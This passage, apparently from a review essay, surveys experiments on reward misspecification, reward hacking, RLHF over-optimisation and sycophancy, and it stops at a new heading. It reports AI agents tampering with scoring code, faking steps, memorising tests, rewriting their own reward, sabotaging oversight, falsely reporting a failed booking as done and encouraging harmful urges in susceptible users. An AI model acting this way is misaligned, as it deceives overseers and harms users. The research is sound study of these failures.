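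Developers already use rough versions of some of these objectives, usually without deliberately choosing them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's view at that moment. Standard training of language models on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

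People often want some influence from a tutor or a therapist, and unambiguous improvement is the most cautious way to allow it. But it gives every possible version of a person a veto. The converted Bob and the original Bob disagree so completely that the AI may do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. In doing so, people rely on judgements that the formal model leaves out. Suppose the system shows Bob solid evidence against a lifelong belief, and he hates this at first but later values it. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would now approve of the influence. An objective that depends only on those rewards has to treat the two cases alike.

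## Experiments with reward modules written by programmers

Theorems about reward maximisers take the reward function as given. In practice, somebody has to write it and a training process has to turn it into behaviour. Researchers can observe both steps in experiments. They usually pick a task small enough that they can compute how well an agent achieves the true goal, then compare that with the reward it collects.

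### Experts writing rewards

In a test task called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

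The task description already contained a good reward function, which gave 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 when it was. Every available learning algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added something to it. In the end, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task for at least some placements of the food and water.

One participant set the rewards at −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this function is to drink for ever, because the agent adds up its rewards, even though the values look sensible as a ranking of situations. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at nearly every step, or about 60 in all. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to it has only a 39% chance of arriving before it is thirsty again, and it then gets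 −1 for every step it spends hungry and thirsty. Most participants (83%) talked about ranking situations, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Participants also discarded good reward functions. They tested each function with whatever algorithm they had picked, and a function that suits one algorithm may be useless with another. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did far better with some standard algorithm. One of them dropped a function that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 experts had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

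The earlier arguments against hand-written goals concerned things people can't define, such as happiness. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study knew exactly what they wanted and could have written it in one line. They made mistakes when turning that goal into a sum of rewards, which is a more ordinary difficulty and perhaps easier to fix. But most of them were students working on an unfamiliar toy problem, and a professional with a month for the task might do better.

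Better tools seem to help. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function matches a person's ranking of possible histories. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose someone prefers a safe drive to a parked car and a parked car to a crash, while the reward function swaps the first two. The rankings agree on two pairs out of three, so the score is 1/3. In a study that again used Hungry Thirsty, 11 practitioners picked a reward function that trained a good agent 41% more often when they saw this score. However, they were choosing between functions, which is easier than writing one. The score can also expose a flaw only if it appears in the histories the person ranks,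 so someone would have to include a history in which the agent drinks for ever.

### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A flawed reward function may do little harm while the agent is too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and diabetes treatment.

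In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 19 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second if nobody joins, and all 20 travel at 25 if the last car merges. Stopping that car on the slip road gives a higher average speed, 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 metres per second, but its passengers never arrive. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road.

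For five of the nine rewards, true performance fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. Extrapolating a trend would not predict such a sudden drop, which is a problem for anyone who monitors agents this way.

The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the rewards included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse results as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, and four of them led to worse results. This fits the earlier arithmetic about tidying and plants, in which an omission did the owner far more harm than a wrong weight. But Pan and colleagues chose the flaws, so the proportions don't show how often designers make each kind of mistake.

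Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to increase as models grew. Later evidence is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold of the kind they described. In its coding environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of 8%, while base models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45–50%. But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, though the largest still had a rate of 11.9% under the best conditions.

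In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small file parser to a whole operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that used the same features in combination. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the drop in pass rate from the visible to the hidden tests. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models again did better, with smaller drops, but the drop was never zero. It also grew with the size of the job. The worst drop was 21 percentage points for jobs of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those of over 25,000 lines.

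That measure probably overstates the hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly hacking. But an agent that honestly builds every feature of a database and then can't get them to work together shows the same kind of drop. Weaker models would fail this way more often, which could account for much of the trend.

The results might also differ because of how the tasks are scored. In the traffic simulation, the behaviour with the highest reward is bad, so a better optimiser does more harm. In *SpecBench*, a correct program gets full marks on both sets of tests, so a more able agent has less need of a shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general hypothesis for why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Whether it does appears to depend on whether honest work can earn as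 much as the exploit, and on how hard the honest work is.

### The gridworlds revisited

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny environments for testing reinforcement learners. Several of them have two scores. The agent receives an *observed reward* but never sees the *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these grids into text and had four language models play them without special training.

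In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a penalty square, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it gets reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction and can also move back and forth over one arrow. Safe Interruptibility tests whether the agent avoids or disables an off switch.

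| Environment | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Boat Race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

The last score in the table shows that Qwen3-235B-Thinking didn't resist interruption, but this isn't evidence that it accepted human control. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked straight into the square and, after being shut down, concluded that it must have picked the item up.

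The bad scores need the same care, because a low hidden score may only mean that the model guessed the wrong task. Çağatan and Zhao's prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but they left out the goal, the rules and the reward so that models wouldn't recognise a famous test and adjust their behaviour to suit it. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short route across a square that sometimes carried a penalty, whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that was after reward would have gone round the square when the penalty applied, so the models seem more likely to have been unaware of the penalty than to have been cheating.

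To test this explanation, Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They still conclude that missing instructions aren't the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without any. But that result shows only that one model could guess the task. Stating the objective closed more than half of the gap between the two models' scores, so ambiguity was evidently a large part of why Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored poorly. Çağatan and Zhao ran this check in only one environment.

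Their training experiments are more informative. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both the observed and the hidden reward, so any later gap between the two came from the training. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter version reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest versions learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

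Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration. Their training program compares four attempts at a time and makes the model more likely to repeat the better ones. If a model tries the safe route in one attempt out of a hundred, only about 4% of these groups include a safe attempt. The researchers tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory, finer feedback on individual steps and more randomness, but the models still learned the same habits.

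For Absent Supervisor, though, limited exploration can explain only part of the result. When the supervisor is away, the observed reward favours the short route, so an agent that had tried everything would still take it. In Boat Race, by contrast, going back and forth doesn't score higher than doing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 24.07 by doing laps, slightly more than the trained models, which had settled on going back and forth because it was the first strategy that worked.

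### How often agents take shortcuts

Rates of reward hacking in realistic work are harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what counts as a hack. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, and the working environment also offered shortcuts of the sort found in common testing set-ups. Automatic rules then sorted the logged behaviour into six categories:

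- using answers that happen to lie near the task;
- tampering with the code or settings that do the scoring;
- skipping required steps or faking their results;
- exploiting weaknesses in how the grader reads or scores an answer;
- tailoring the work to the visible checks;
- disrupting the evaluation.

Skipping or faking steps made up 31% of the exploits, and using nearby answers made up 24%. The second category is debatable, and much easier to excuse than faking a result. The instructions didn't mention integrity or forbid any file, so consulting a stray index could reasonably be seen as resourceful.

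| Model | Share of runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. The company then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, while V3's further training relied mainly on worked examples. R1-Zero had the higher rate of cheating in all four families of tasks. Because the models differ in everything that happened after the initial training, the comparison can't establish whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat or the worked examples taught V3 not to. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

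Models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one company. But reinforcement learning alone can't be enough to produce exploits, because the two Claude models at the top of the table were also trained with it. Skill doesn't inevitably lead to cheating either, since Opus 4.5 completed more tasks than any other model.

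When Thaman hardened the environment, mainly by protecting the files and checks that matter for scoring, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative fall of 87.7%. The models still completed almost as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%). This is good news for anyone who runs such agents, but it shows that the models had fewer opportunities to exploit the environment, and they may be as inclined to do so as before.

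The harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts but took more steps to complete honestly, typically 23 instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rise is too small to be reliable on its own for the two models that had a rate of zero on the easier versions, but the pattern across models is clear. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on harder ones.

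In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games so that a program could detect each use with certainty. This avoided much of the argument over how to define hacking. Twelve models used the shortcuts in 17.2% of runs on average. Here too, harder games led to more hacking in most cases. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it, and a model that had hacked once in a series of games nearly always did so again. A model's hacking rate with one kind of shortcut is a poor guide to its rate with another, which limits the value of ranking models by how often they hack. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden file of answers but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

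### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that after a model learned to cheat on programming tests, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. They had given the model knowledge of some hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company actually used. The misbehavior included sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims.

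Three measures limited the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the trainers tell the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable. A model trained this way still learns to hack, but it no longer learns to defy its instructions by hacking, and that seems to weaken the link between the two.

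Earlier work had suggested the same thing. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks and found that some rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in under 1% of cases, and that further training did not eliminate either the capacity or the behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack on coding tasks became more likely to deceive about its use of tools and to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model trained without the hacking became less likely to do either.

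Outsiders could not check the Anthropic result directly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor the company's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though the prompt also asked them not to use them. When the models were instead taught about the hacks through about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

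The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst run that relied on documents alone had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests. A 65% rate on one test, which concerned framing a colleague, accounts for about 10.8 of those 12.8 points, so the model was close to normal on the others. A control model, trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled, also drifted towards misbehaviour, which makes it harder to attribute the drift to hacking. Training on the documents had already made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning.

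Inoculation prompting didn't clearly work either. The highest rates on two of the tests came from models given these prompts, but Golechha and colleagues ran each prompt only once, on a small model.

Reward hacking can spread into wider misbehaviour, but there is no good evidence yet that it usually does. The replication used smaller models and simpler tasks, and either difference could explain the weaker result. Reassuring results also need checking in more than one context because, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in response to particular triggers.

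### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The reward module was flawed in all these experiments. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Wang and colleagues list it among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but it needs a different remedy because the reward function has no mistake to correct.

The standard example is the coin game mentioned earlier, from a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues. When they moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. It had kept its abilities but was using them for something nobody had asked for. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same reward, just as both rules for a tidy room had fitted all 500 photographs. Moving the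 coin in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

Later that year Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert partner and learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept doing so even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, which is evidence against the idea that it was pursuing reward.

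Models failed in two of the revived gridworlds for different reasons. In Distributional Shift, where the obstacles move between training and testing, GPT-5-mini did badly without training because it misjudged its own position beside the lava, which is a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 models did nearly as well in testing as in training. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward is also the true measure, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the episode, and with it the penalty of 1 for every step, so a model that can't find its destination loses less reward by drowning early than by continuing to walk. The reward function ranked the options correctly, but training settled on a poor one.

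### Exploits as evidence of reward-seeking

An exploit can come from a wish for reward, a habit learned in training, or a misreading of the task. An experiment can separate these explanations only if each predicts different behaviour.

A few of the results come close to showing whether the models were seeking reward. Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and others that their existence depended on it. This made little difference to how often they hacked, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. One would not expect this from agents intent on reward, although a model may not believe such threats. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the exploits by models with readable reasoning came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short. Those models seem to have regarded the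 shortcut as a way of getting the job done. But written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice, and the remaining 28% of exploits had no stated reason.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* offers some contrary evidence. It measured how well models could predict what a grader would accept, and found that hacking became visible only in models that had developed this ability. Knowing what a grader will accept is a precondition for pursuing it, but a model can know this without pursuing it. An instruction-trained Llama 3 model scored highest on this measure, yet it hacked less than the other instruction-trained models.

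Absent Supervisor would be a better test if the prompt described the penalty for crossing the square and whether the supervisor was present. A model seeking reward would then cross only when the supervisor was away, while one following the rule for its own sake would always go round. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3's beliefs about its grader uses the same logic and is still more direct evidence of reward-seeking than any exploit rate.

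Even a clean result of that kind would not show how often the behaviour arises by itself. Experimenters plant the shortcut, supply the knowledge of the hack or choose the sequence of tasks, because the behaviour might otherwise take a long time to appear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews the field and concludes that the main uncertainty is now whether models would behave in these ways under natural conditions, rather than whether they can.

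## Experiments with goals learned from people

In training on human comparisons, a reward model learns from people's judgements and the agent learns from the reward model. This combines the two remedies, so it can fail in the same ways as either one.

### Training on comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method's modern form. The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model learns from these choices while the agent learns from the reward model, so the person soon judges behaviour that earlier judgements helped to produce.

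The reward model gives each step of a clip a number. If r_A and r_B are the totals for clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

The reward model predicts choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies the noisily rational formula to a choice between two options. Suppose the household robot carries a cup upright in clip A and drags it along the table in clip B, and the reward model's totals are 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted probability that the owner will choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. That is 0.20 if the owner picks A and 1.70 if they pick B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more. Totals of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends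 only on the difference between them.

Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on standard movement tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. It did better in the driving game Enduro than an agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

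The best-known result is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. This is a single example judged by the method's inventors, but it illustrates why the method became popular.

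The same announcement describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues found another failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Continued feedback prevented this, much as regular updates protect the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

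In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned the method into a research programme, which they called reward modelling. They assumed that a machine can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. When a result is too hard for an unaided person to judge, they proposed that agents trained in the same way should help. For example, a person evaluating an agent that writes novels might have one assistant check the plot and another the grammar. Later experiments have raised doubts about both assumptions.

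### Over-optimisation

Training can push the agent towards outputs unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Developers of language models therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard objective that Wang and colleagues set out, the agent maximises

average score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. It is zero if they haven't changed, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

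Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can move a model before higher scores stop meaning better answers. Having people judge the outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a model against one of these smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

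They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of KL, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. As d grows, the term with b takes over and the gold score falls, even while the small reward model's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

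| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The formulas imply that the gold score returns to its starting level when KL reaches 4 times its value at the score's peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

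Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold scores. Suppose gold scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and the small model's score adds independent bell-curve noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that the small model scores at 5 has an expected gold score of 4, because its high score is partly luck. An answer it scores at 10 has an expected gold score of 8, so more optimisation still helps. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as mistakes that get larger as answers become more unusual.

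Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't make over-optimisation worse, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. That differs from Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where only the larger networks learned the exploit. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

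Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so each extra draw adds less than the one before. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

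σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so developers gain nothing by letting K grow faster than the logarithm of M. Comparisons also run into steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring the constants, doubling the gain they can support would take the fourth power of their number, which means going from 1,000 to a trillion.

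Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each reward model could reach rose in line with √(log M), even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Newer models therefore seem to follow a similar law, at least up to the peak, the part of the curve this study measured. Neither study used human preferences, and a person's judgement may be harder to imitate than a larger network's.

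### Raters who like agreement

Gao and colleagues' gold model was right by definition, but real raters sometimes reward things that developers don't want. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for this in comparison data that Anthropic had collected. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that they found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Researchers call this flattery *sycophancy*.

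A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a language model initially agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than an otherwise equal correction. The fully trained model then agrees 41% of the time if λ is 1, and 76% of the time if λ is 0.25.

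*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this process from biased comparisons to a biased reward model to a more sycophantic language model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole method.) It proposes forbidding any increase in agreement during training, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. This would not remove any sycophancy the model had already learned from imitating human writing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that it was still unclear how much sycophancy comes from imitation and how much from RLHF.

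*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. I think this is right if the extra comparisons come from the same raters working in the same conditions, because a more accurate reward model would only match their preferences more closely. But raters who could see the correct answer would choose differently, and a reward model trained on their choices would have less of the bias.

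### Evaluators who miss errors

Raters may also fail to recognise the truth even when they want it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used tasks with known answers, so they could tell when an evaluator was wrong.

In one of Wen and colleagues' two tasks, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one built for this task and one from general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the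 two easiest tests. This roughly matched how the evaluators worked, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
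| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort.

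Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no support for the original claims. The study still shows that experienced readers and programmers can miss a great deal when time is short, because its models did fool the human evaluators. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces models that mislead people.

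### Users who are easy to influence

Paid raters are expensive, while companies can get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free. Williams and colleagues studied the effects of training a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and in most settings they also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate the users. In each round they collected conversations, picked those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them.

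The simulated users gave the kind of flawed feedback that some real people might give. In one setting, they asked for support with a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them, which it began to do within a few rounds. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

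The researchers then made only some of the users in the first setting susceptible. Even when these were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could learn to respond differently to different users because each conversation included background about the user. Encouraging harmful behaviour in the 2% did not reduce the model's approval from the other 98%. A paid rater is harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

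The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In the 2% experiment, the trained model's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original's even without the extra safety data. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

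When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Training had never used such reasoning, so the model had learned to rationalise without being directly rewarded for it. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning would need to allow for such rationalisations.

Williams and colleagues chose feedback that rewarded harm, so their experiment doesn't measure how many real users would give it. It shows that a fairly simple training method can find and exploit a small group of such users. They cited Wen and colleagues' study as a sign that similar effects occur with real people. That support is now much weaker, and Carroll co-wrote both the user-feedback study and the critique.

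### Learning how people go wrong

A machine can try to infer people's goals from their actions instead of asking for ratings, but it then has to separate their goals from their mistakes. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a person's way of planning from data instead of relying on a formula chosen by the designers. In place of people, they used programs in small grid worlds, with built-in faults such as short-sightedness or overconfidence.

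Shah and colleagues had to add an assumption, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem requires, so they either told the learner the true reward in some of the worlds or assumed that the demonstrator planned nearly perfectly. Learning the planner sometimes recovered the reward better than assuming the wrong kind of planner did. But a network that could learn to plan planned much less accurately than an exact program, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what they know about people.

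A robot can also report what it is unsure of. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. An ordinary learning algorithm would infer that the distance doesn't matter.

Their method gives each feature i its own measure of the teacher's attention, βᵢ, in place of a single β for the whole task:

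P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ), summed over the features.

Here φᵢ is the feature's total over the demonstration and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢ × θᵢ, so a feature that the person values but neglected looks like one they don't value. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more in the demonstrations than in simulations where the demonstrator controls them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

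In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better by asking these targeted questions than by asking random ones or collecting more data. Merker and colleagues use a language model to pick out the features a person is likely to care about, which partly answers Soares's worry that a machine might spend its first week asking about wind patterns. But the robot can ask only about features on its list. A test based on variation also seems likely to miss features that never changed. If the laptop was always in the same far corner, its distance would hardly vary, and the robot might conclude that the teacher had been controlling that distance carefully.

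### An assistance game in Minecraft

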